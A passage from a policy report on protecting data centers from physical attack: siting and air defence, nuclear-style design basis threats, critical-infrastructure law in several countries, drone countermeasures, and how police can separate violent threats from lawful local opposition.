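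Splitting a campus into several separate sites would limit how much one strike could destroy, but it would not make any building stronger, and the sites would need more guarding. A square campus of 26 square kilometres has a boundary of about 20 km. Five square sites with the same total area would have a combined boundary of about 46 km, and air defences would have to cover five places instead of one.

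The UAE was preparing air defences around OpenAI's data center in April, according to Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*. But air defences are scarce, and James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes told Euronews (2026) that data centers are not a country's highest priority in a missile war, when it also has to defend refineries and desalination plants. RUSI's *Fighting for the Light* called more air defence the most effective way to protect Ukraine's energy system, but warned that it would not prevent damage on its own.

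The Gulf's interest in building underground is partly a response to the war, but crowded cities had already started moving infrastructure below ground to save space, according to il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026). The article also reports a plan to bury the fuel stores at one of Dubai's airports.

### When protection moves the risk

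An attacker who finds a data center too well guarded may give up or switch to an easier target, such as a substation, a contractor's depot or the home of a local official. Security specialists call this switch displacement.

Better fences at a data center can leave the district as a whole worse off if they divert attackers to a target where an attack does more damage. Suppose the fences cut the yearly chance of an attack on the data center from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. An attack there would cost the company $10 million, so the fences save it an average of $60,000 a year. If half of the deterred attackers turn to a nearby substation, the yearly chance of an attack there rises by 0.3 percentage points. An attack on the substation would cost residents and businesses $30 million, so their average loss rises by $90,000 a year, which is more than the company saves. If only a tenth of the deterred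 attackers moved on, the added loss would be $18,000 a year, and the fences would do more good than harm.

Nobody knows what fraction of attackers move to another target when a data center is well protected. Attackers have cut power cables in Berlin and shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis, but there is no public evidence that they first considered a data center and found it too secure. They may have wanted those targets from the start. The possibility of displacement is therefore a reason to consider targets outside the site when spending money on security, but it doesn't justify neglecting basic security at the site itself.

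A company that already has basic security might do more good by helping the utility buy cameras or a spare transformer than by adding another fence. Spare parts and copies of data kept at distant sites also reduce the damage from an attack without diverting the attacker to another target. Contractors should get the same threat warnings as the company's staff and a way to report suspicious approaches.

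A councillor who votes on a data center's permit should not depend on its owner for protection such as a home alarm. The police or the local authority should decide which officials need protection and provide it. If the company contributes money, it should do so through a public fund that also covers officials who oppose the project.

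## What should governments do?

A company can reasonably pay for fences, guards and spare transformers, but it cannot buy a missile battery, and no government would want it to. Most of the difficult policy questions concern cases in between, such as a small drone, a saboteur secretly paid by a foreign government, or an attack on a substation that the data center depends on but doesn't own. Governments have already had to divide this work with the private companies that often own nuclear power plants, which an enemy might also attack.

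### How nuclear plants draw the line

The design basis threat is the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. The state takes responsibility for defending against anything stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes it as the most severe attack that a nuclear plant's own guards must be able to repel. American regulations have included a design basis threat since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

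The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires nuclear plants to prepare for attackers who may come in several groups, may be willing to die and may have help from an employee. The public rule is deliberately general, and confidential documents give the details, which officials can update without rewriting the rule. Each plant bases its security plan on this description of the threat and tests the plan in exercises against mock attackers.

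The commission's staff looked at tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. The commission did not try to describe the worst imaginable attack, because people can always imagine a worse one. To decide how many attackers a plant should expect, the staff analysed hundreds of past terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones.

About 820 of the 919 public comments on the draft rule asked the commission to consider barriers against aircraft, such as a shield of steel beams and cables around each plant. The commission refused, reasoning that stopping an air attack takes military weapons, which made the threat "beyond what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against". But it ordered plants to prepare to limit the damage from a large fire or explosion, whatever the cause. The same division of responsibility would suit data centers, with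 the state handling missile defense, which only it can provide, and operators keeping a copy of their data out of missile range.

An older rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, draws the line differently, based on who the attacker is. A company does not have to design a nuclear plant to withstand attacks by the country's enemies. The rule dates from 1967, when a Florida man objected that a planned reactor near Miami was within reach of an attack from Cuba. For data centers, it is better to base the line on what the attacker can do, because guards cannot know whether an arsonist at the fence is working for a foreign intelligence service.

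### Should the largest data centers have one?

Bloomberg Government reported that some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry think data centers should perhaps be secured more like nuclear plants. The main benefit of a design basis threat is that it would settle who is responsible for what. A government might tell the owner of a one-gigawatt campus to plan for arsonists, a vehicle driven at the gate and a dishonest contractor. The owner would then know what to build, insurers could check it, and the armed forces would know which threats were left to them. A common standard would also stop a company from undercutting its competitors by spending less on protection when its customers would bear much of the loss from an attack.

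The comparison with nuclear plants is weak in one important respect, because copies kept in another region can prevent much of the harm from damage to a data center. That harm comes mostly from stopped services and destroyed records, whereas a damaged reactor can release radiation over a wide area even if there is a second reactor elsewhere. A rule that made every operator hire armed guards could leave less money for those copies.

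Owners would also press the government to relax the standard once it was in force, as the nuclear industry's recent experience suggests. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed looser security rules, which it said would still protect plants adequately. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save the industry and the commission $45 million to $52 million a year. That is about half a million dollars for each of the country's roughly 94 reactors, and some of the savings would come from changes to drug testing rather than to guards. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman objects that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, who may arrive late and lack the training.

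The state might also fail to do its part. If a government takes responsibility for defending data centers against missiles but has no air defences to spare, the company has no duty to prepare and its data center is left unprotected.

For most data centers, a recovery standard would be more useful than a design basis threat. The government would set a recovery time and a recovery point for each essential service, and the company would decide how to meet them. A design basis threat seems worthwhile only for the few campuses whose loss would seriously harm the public and whose owners could not replace them for years. Even for these campuses, it should describe determined criminals and saboteurs rather than a commando raid.

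Current work on American security standards for data centers mostly addresses dangers other than physical attack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a proposal by the policy institute IAPS, recommends a standard that would start with today's best practices and rise in stages until it could stop sophisticated hostile states. Starting low is sensible, but the research it wants governments to fund mainly concerns hacking, compromised hardware and the theft of AI models. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also concentrates on the computing environment. Neither the IAPS proposal nor the NIST draft specifies how long a fence should delay an arsonist.

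### What does "critical infrastructure" mean in law?

Eight days after the first strikes in the Gulf, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread data centers out, treat them as critical infrastructure and stop relying on cybersecurity alone. In November, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026), an analysis for CSIS, made a similar case for protecting the buildings as data centers spread. That case is hard to dispute after Bahrain. But the label "critical infrastructure" can bring duties, help, both or very little, depending on the country.

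Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which put them on the same level as water, energy and emergency services, according to the security company Tenable's *Securing data centers in the agentic AI era*. The government promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and coordination with the emergency services in a crisis, but the designation did not require operators to add physical protection such as fences.

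The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would require data center operators to manage risks to their information systems and report serious incidents, first within 24 hours and more fully within 72. As introduced, it covers data centers with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. The bill is mainly about cybersecurity, but it would cover some physical risks, because a fire or a break-in can endanger an information system.

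Of the European Union's two relevant laws, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive does less to protect data centers, even though it covers physical threats such as sabotage and terrorism. It lists data center providers among the organisations that governments may identify as critical, but Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from the directive's main duties, including the duty to take physical security measures. Governments can still give these companies advice, training and exercises, and may impose stricter national rules.

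The physical duties come instead from Article 21 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires companies to protect their information systems and "the physical environment of those systems" against all hazards. Under a more detailed 2024 regulation, cloud and data center providers must control access to their buildings, plan for the failure of power and other utilities, and reduce the effects of physical threats, including deliberate ones. NIS2's data center category excludes data centers that a company runs for its own use, though the company may be covered for another reason.

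Australia has the clearest physical security duties. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers data storage providers that serve governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure, such as hospitals or power companies. Most must have a written programme for managing risks from hackers, staff, suppliers, intruders and natural hazards. They must, as far as reasonably practicable, control access to the essential parts of a site and test whether their security can detect, delay and respond to an intruder. The board must approve a report on the programme every year. If a company can't or won't deal with a serious incident, the government can order it to act. Since 2024 that power has covered physical incidents as well as cyberattacks.

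A 2024 US presidential memorandum lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and data centers are not one of them. RUSI says American regulations already treat data centers as critical or essential, while the American Security Project says the industry lacks a designation. Both are partly right, because many data centers fall under another sector, such as information technology or communications, but no agency is in charge of data centers as such. In April 2026, after a House hearing on the subject, Bloomberg Government reported that the Trump administration had not signalled any new security requirements for them.

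| Place | Duties on the operator | Do they cover physical security? | Help from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None from the designation; some in the 2025 bill | Partly, under the bill | Threat monitoring and priority access to security agencies |
| European Union | Yes, under NIS2 | Yes, to protect information systems | Advice, training and exercises for critical entities |
| Australia | Yes, for providers that hold important public or infrastructure data | Yes, expressly | Government can direct the response to a serious incident |
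| United States | No national duties specific to data centers | Only in special cases, such as clouds that hold federal systems | Voluntary advice and contact with the FBI |

The American Security Project wants AI data centers to become the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with federal baselines for physical security and cybersecurity. This would be an improvement because it would give one agency clear responsibility. But a presidential memorandum cannot give an agency power over private companies that Congress has not granted, so the president could create the sector without creating any enforceable duties. The proposal also relies on an existing law for incident reports, but that law covers cyber incidents, so an arson attack that damaged no computer system might go unreported. If Congress acts, it should also require operators to report serious physical attacks, because the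 few cases that appear in the news are not enough to judge the risk well.

Australia's approach is the best model of the four because its duties depend on what a data center holds as well as its size. A small site with a state's hospital records may matter more than a huge one that trains AI models. But the Australian law barely covers war, so a provider could meet every duty in it and still keep both copies of a hospital's records within range of the same missiles.

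### Who may stop a drone?

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots one down over its own data center may be committing a federal crime. Jamming the drone's radio link is illegal for a private company. The company can legally watch for drones with cameras, radar or microphones, but federal agencies warned in 2020 that using equipment that reads the signals between a drone and its pilot could break wiretapping laws.

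Until December 2025, only a few federal departments could legally disable a threatening drone, and only to protect certain places and events. The annual defence law that Congress passed that month extended the power to state and local police and to prison agencies. Officers need federal training and approved equipment, and the drone must pose a credible threat. They may protect critical infrastructure, among other sites, so data center owners have a reason to want their buildings classed as critical infrastructure.

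The change will be of limited use. A drone flying at 50 km/h covers two kilometres in less than two and a half minutes, so police who are ten minutes away will arrive too late. Trained officers would help mainly when a specific warning has already brought them to the site, or when they are looking for a pilot who keeps coming back.

It seems premature for Congress to let companies' own guards disable drones. Most unauthorised flights are probably harmless, jamming can disrupt other people's equipment, and a disabled drone could fall on people or property. There has been no known drone attack on an American data center to justify those risks. It would be better to train and equip a few police officers in each county where data centers cluster. Goldenberg (2026), in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need to be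 involved in planning and that the industry should support their preparations. That support should go through the county's ordinary budget so that the police do not come to depend on one company.

### What must a utility protect?

After the 2013 shooting at the Metcalf substation in California, federal energy regulators ordered the industry to write a mandatory standard for physical security, known as CIP-014. Owners of large transmission substations must first identify any that could destabilize the grid or cause a spreading blackout if an attack disabled them, and an independent reviewer checks the list. For each site on the list, the owner assesses the threats, writes a security plan and has another outside reviewer examine the plan.

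The standard covers only the substations whose loss could endanger the wider grid. It was not meant for substations like the ones shot at in Moore County, North Carolina, whose loss blacked out only the local area. After that attack, regulators asked the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the standard, whether it should cover more sites. NERC advised against expanding it in 2023. States can set their own rules for smaller substations, but these rules vary.

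A substation can therefore be vital to a data center without falling under the standard. The gap may narrow as campuses grow, because a sudden loss of demand can also disturb the grid. The American Security Project reports that large data centers have unexpectedly disconnected from two of the country's main grids, which led the industry to change how it models and monitors them. A substation that supplies a gigawatt campus might therefore qualify because its loss could affect other users of the grid.

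Regulators could also require extra protection for any substation that supplies a data center running essential public services. They should make the data center's owner pay, since neighbours already worried about their electricity bills would have good reason to object to paying for it. Many of these data centers would not need the rule because they have generators and a second power connection.

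### Which services depend on which sites?

A government cannot decide which data centers deserve special protection until it knows what runs in them. RUSI's analysts say most states do not know which critical services depend on which cloud companies' sites, or where those sites are. Regulators usually supervise banks and hospitals but not the computing they rent.

One attack could affect all ten hospitals in an area, even if they buy their records software from four different companies. Three of those companies might rent from the same cloud region, and the fourth might keep its backups there. None of the hospitals could discover this alone, because each sees only its own contract.

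Some laws already require companies to disclose or record part of their dependence on technology suppliers. In Australia, the operator of a hospital or power company covered by the critical infrastructure act must tell its data storage provider when the provider holds its business-critical data. EU financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and regulators use these registers to identify the suppliers the whole industry depends on. The American Security Project wants a permanent body that would bring together the agencies for water, energy, communications and data centers, make the mapping of dependencies compulsory and run joint exercises.

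A complete map would also be valuable to an attacker, and it would soon be out of date because cloud companies move software between sites. The government can manage both problems by recording each essential service and its backups by region and zone rather than by rack, letting very few people see the whole map, and updating it after major moves.

Governments should do the mapping first. It costs little compared with concrete or missiles, and it would show which sites need stricter rules and which services only need a copy farther away.

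### Which AI work may sit abroad?

In May 2025 the United States announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Brookings argued in August 2026 that the US government should decide which kinds of work may go to which countries, and under what conditions, rather than simply allow or forbid such projects. A host government might demand access to data, or use its control of the site as leverage in a dispute. The United States might also become committed to defending expensive buildings in a dangerous region, which Brookings compares with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips.

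Brookings has not yet published its framework, but part of the answer may be to treat inference and training differently. Inference is easier to move if a site fails, and a thief would most want an unreleased model. A government worried about war or theft could therefore let a company run released models in the Gulf while keeping its most advanced training at home or in a safer allied country.

Keeping training in the United States has drawbacks. Power and permits can take years in parts of the country, and many communities do not want the buildings. A wealthy Gulf state may offer land, electricity and investment together. The American Security Project also worries that countries may turn to Chinese suppliers if American data centers attract attacks. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is funding the Brookings project, and Google has an obvious interest in where it may build. Brookings says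 its authors reach their own conclusions.

According to the American Security Project, no American legal framework sets out what the government owes to a privately owned data center abroad, or who is liable if an attack disables it. Governments should settle these questions before construction. An agreement with the host country could state who provides air defence, who pays for it, and who can authorise moving data out of the country in an emergency. The provision on moving data would cost almost nothing and would have mattered most to customers in Bahrain.

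### Who pays, and who goes without?

Companies that profit from data centers should pay for ordinary protection there. Data center owners include some of the richest companies in the world, so any public spending on their security can be criticized as a subsidy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that governments should not spend "scarce public funds on a lucrative industry" through tax cuts or cheap energy. It was discussing how to attract data centers, but the same reasoning applies to fences and guards.

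Governments should pay for measures that mainly benefit the public, such as dependency maps, threat warnings and distant backups for a small public hospital. The American Security Project estimates that extra defences would cost $2 billion, but does not specify how much of that taxpayers should pay. The estimate is rough because it relies on a property adviser's guide to the cost of building data centers.

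Air defence is harder, because the main constraint is the supply of interceptors rather than money. By the Ukrainian energy minister's figures for Patriot interceptors, stopping ten ballistic missiles would cost $60 million to $90 million. The owner of a one-gigawatt campus could easily pay that, since it is about 0.2 percent of what the campus costs. But factories make interceptors slowly, and one fired over a data center cannot also protect a desalination plant.

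Charging the owner would therefore address the complaint about subsidy but not the shortage. It could even make matters worse if paying got a company protected before a power station. Governments should rank sites by how much their loss would harm the public, which would put most data centers below water and electricity. Brookings says air defences and strengthened buildings may not be reliable against long attacks by swarms of cheap drones. An air defence battery is also a military target, so placing one beside a data center puts the people who work there in more danger.

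Ranking sites by public harm would awkwardly favour a company that keeps everything in one place over one that keeps copies abroad, because the second company's customers could manage without the building. RUSI asks what companies owe a state that protects them. As a start, governments should not assign any air defence to a data center until its operator has the essential services there, and their data, ready to run from somewhere the same war cannot reach.

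## How can sites be protected without treating lawful opponents as suspects?

Police who protect data centers have to find a few violent people among the many who object lawfully. In several recent polls, most Americans opposed building a data center near them. If police treat opposition as a warning sign, they put about half the country under suspicion and learn almost nothing about who is dangerous.

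### How large is the opposition?

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 measures that voters passed to restrict or oppose development, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

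Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so national polls are a better guide to opinion across the country. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that in March seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found less opposition, 49 percent, in a survey that ended the same month, perhaps partly because the two pollsters worded their questions differently. By July, Annenberg's figure had risen to 61 percent. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* suggests opposition was still high in late November.

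People mostly give practical reasons for opposing data centers. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard* describes a Gallup follow-up in which about half of opponents mentioned heavy resource use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. Half said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38 percent in January, and 49 percent said they were mostly bad for nearby quality of life, up from 30 percent.

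### What did the leaked documents contain?

In May 2026 WIRED wrote about more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Agencies were turning their attention to what they call "anti-technology extremists", according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. One intelligence and counterterrorism office warned that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'*.

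A bulletin from Philadelphia shows how such a warning can go wrong. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the city's police department, sent it to police agencies around the country in December 2025, and Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a copy for *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The center's analysts judged that violent extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. They cited news reports and social media posts, including an unnamed user's wish to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*.

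The analysts acknowledged they had no specific information about a plan to attack a data center in the area. They still told police that three planned sites could attract protests, and they listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists, although the First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly.

The analysts had some reason to worry. Arsonists had attacked the site in Meudon the month before, and the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco followed four months later. But police can warn each other about arson without listing protest as a sign of it. "Disruptive" might mean blocking a road, which police may need to plan for as a traffic problem and sometimes a minor offence, but knowing who blocks roads does little to help them predict who will set a fire.

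Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle he was troubled that the center associated AI sceptics with terrorists. Pennsylvania has made a similar mistake before. In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking.

Commentators on the left and right have made similar objections. The Inquirer's *You hate data centers. They think you could be a terrorist* (2026) criticises police and politicians for portraying opponents as terrorists or Chinese dupes. From the right, The Blaze's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* accuses the authorities of inventing a vague threat to justify surveillance and arrests. People have attacked data center sites and officials, so the threat is not invented, but the bulletin gave police very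 little they could use to prevent an attack.

Republican lawmakers, suspecting Chinese influence, asked the FBI in June to investigate opposition to data centers. Collins (2026) points out in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans lead 55 percent of that opposition. A foreign government may well try to amplify the dispute, and the FBI can investigate the accounts that government runs, but this doesn't justify investigating a farmer who is worried about a well.

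### Arrests and threats at public meetings

Police arrested at least 37 people in 2026 for protesting against data centers, according to a Futurism count cited in Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026). Most were peaceful and had broken only minor rules. A farmer in Oklahoma was arrested after speaking a few seconds past the time limit, and a teacher in Kansas was arrested after clapping for someone else's speech.

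The chair of a council meeting has to keep order, or the loudest people will decide who gets to speak. The chair can do this by switching off a microphone or calling a short break. Arresting someone for speaking a few seconds over their time is out of proportion, and it may convince everyone in the room that the council had already made up its mind.

Officials also have good reason to be afraid. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials and arrests of residents. The township treasurer in Michigan who resigned over death threats belonged to a board that had sided with the project's opponents by voting against rezoning farmland for the data center, according to the Miami Herald. The project went ahead after a settlement, and residents then tried to recall board members.

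A specific threat deserves a police response, unlike applause at a meeting. In California, sheriff's deputies arrested a 22-year-old man accused of using a Facebook group to make explicit threats of violence against a data center developer, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. He faces a felony charge. The county did not publish the posts, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious they were.

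### Should companies keep watch on their critics?

Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activism against AI. Whether such a system is reasonable depends on what it collects. After the firebomb at Sam Altman's home, any AI company would want to know about threats to its staff and protests outside its offices. But it does not need a list of who attends those protests, and such a list would be more dangerous if the company gave it to the police.

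*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that AI industry groups want a critical infrastructure designation that would let companies and federal agencies exchange more information about American citizens. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in August that AI needs its own category because almost every other critical sector now uses it. Boguslaw's sources expect that the designation would mainly increase surveillance of critics.

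That is a prediction. A designation could also help by making one agency responsible for data centers. Congress could keep that benefit and limit the danger by requiring companies to report attacks and specific threats while forbidding them to share information about lawful political activity.

Companies can also cast suspicion on opponents through public statements. After the Indianapolis shooting, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, blamed opponents' "increasingly heated and false language". Heatmap's reporter objected to the word "false", because data centers can harm the environment and raise the cost of living. The coalition was right that officials should be able to work without fear of violence, but it could have condemned the gunman without blaming people who had only complained about a data center.

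### Can suspicion produce the violence it is meant to prevent?

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who proposed the idea of the accountability gap, and Lubrano both think that treating lawful opponents as suspects can lead some of them to violence. Suppose a woman objects to a data center at a hearing, and the police respond by asking about her politics. She may conclude that peaceful complaint is useless and risky. Extremists have been telling her that technology is a means of surveillance and control, and the police have just given her a reason to believe them. Most people in her position would still never hurt anyone, but if thousands have the same experience, a few might become violent.

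Lubrano extends the argument to radicals who want to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and nonviolent means. He thinks treating them like arsonists would be counterproductive, but he also warns that doing nothing would let violent ideas spread.

Limited evidence suggests that engaging with opponents can reduce escalation. Veilleux-Lepage relies partly on research by Dieter Rucht, who compared movements against nuclear power in different countries. Governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them saw more radical action. At a 1977 protest against a French nuclear plant at Creys-Malville, police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100, and parts of the movement later turned to sabotage.

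However, governments may crack down hardest on movements that are already becoming violent, so repression may be partly a result of the violence. Comparing a few countries cannot easily separate cause from effect. The recent American attacks don't settle the question either. The Indianapolis shooting came less than a week after the councillor backed a data center, and the suspect in San Francisco had written about human extinction. Neither fact is evidence of anger over how police treat protesters.

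If closed political channels are the danger, the November votes should be reassuring, because opponents used a lawful channel and nearly always won. The Michigan case is more worrying because residents persuaded their board to vote no and still got the data center.

A stronger reason not to monitor opponents in general is that it would hardly ever find an attacker. Annenberg's 61 percent amounts to nearly 150 million adult citizens. Suppose 100 of them were preparing an attack, probably far more than the real number, and police flagged one opponent in every thousand for angry posts. Even if all 100 attackers were among the 150,000 people flagged, police would have to check about 1,500 people to find each one.

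Treating lawful opponents as suspects would also discourage them from reporting threats. If a member of a protest group starts talking about explosives, the other members are the people most likely to notice, and they are less likely to call the police if the police already have files on them.

### Acting on preparation

The Counter Extremism Project recommends that analysts disregard mere opposition to AI and look for signs that someone has picked a target, scouted it, acquired the means to attack it or begun to act. It also warns against dismissing every hostile comment as empty talk. The FBI caught Seth Pendley, who plotted to blow up an Amazon data center, because someone reported his posts. If the FBI had waited for him to act, it might have been too late to prevent the attack.

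Someone's speech can therefore justify a closer look if they threaten or plan violence, but not if they only express an opinion. The responses in this table are one way to apply that rule.

| What police learn | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A resident calls data centers a disaster and joins a protest | None, apart from ordinary planning for a large crowd |
| Someone posts that all data centers should burn, with no place or plan | Check briefly for a target or plan, and keep no file if there is none |
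| Someone threatens a named councillor or site | Warn the target and investigate the threat |
| Someone studies a site's guards and tries to buy explosives | Open a full investigation at once, whatever the person's politics |

A federal regulation already sets useful limits on shared criminal intelligence databases. Agencies that use federal money to run such a database need reasonable suspicion of a crime before storing information about a person, and they may not record political views unless those relate directly to the crime. They must also review or delete each entry within five years. But a general bulletin that names nobody can fall outside these rules and still lead thousands of officers to suspect protesters.

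Fusion centers could apply similar limits to their bulletins. Each bulletin should begin by stating whether the center knows of an actual plot, leave out lawful events, and expire after a few months unless new evidence appears. An outside auditor could check how many bulletins helped stop a crime. The Philadelphia center could have described the methods of past arsonists and given a number to call, which would have been more useful than a list of places where people might protest.

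Companies should follow the same principle when they contact the police. They should pass on a threatening message with enough context to understand it, but not the membership list of the Facebook group where it appeared.

Residents also need a hearing that can change the result. The Counter Extremism Project recommends open approvals, disclosure of energy and water use, real consultation and accessible appeals. A council should hold its hearing before it commits to a project, and publish the reasons for its decision afterward. If a legal settlement later overrides the vote, as in Michigan, officials should publish the terms and explain why they accepted them. These steps give opponents a fair chance of winning but not a veto, and some will still be furious when they lose.

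### What can a data center keep secret?

Secrecy is one of opponents' main complaints, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S.*, and companies can lose projects over it. City councils in Chandler and Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected major proposals amid anger over nondisclosure agreements with companies such as Amazon, according to Newser's *Data Center Backlash Upends Local Politics Nationwide*.

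Companies may have commercial reasons for these agreements, such as keeping land prices down or hiding their plans from competitors. Security is not the real reason if a company intends to announce its name and the size of the site once it has a permit, because an attacker will soon know both. Meanwhile, the secrecy keeps residents from learning them while they can still object.

Hiding a site's location does little for security, because a building the size of several football fields is visible to neighbours and in satellite images. Whether to publish energy use is harder to decide, because an attacker can infer from a large figure that a site is important. But researchers already publish estimates for the biggest campuses, and residents need a figure to judge how a project will affect their bills. In Grove City, Ohio, voters decided in November that any development using more than 20 megawatts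 or 500,000 gallons of water a day needs their approval, a rule that nobody can apply if a project's power and water use are secret.

The operator should publish the owner's name, the maximum power and water demand, the expected noise, and any tax breaks. It can withhold guard schedules, camera positions, cable routes and floor plans.

Some details are useful to both residents and attackers. Residents may want to know whether the local grid can cope with a new campus, but a full answer could reveal which equipment the campus depends on. An independent engineer could examine the plans in confidence and publish only the conclusions, including who would pay for any upgrades. The government of a country under missile attack could reasonably withhold more, such as which buildings hold military systems, but that wouldn't justify a commercial developer in Ohio hiding its water use.
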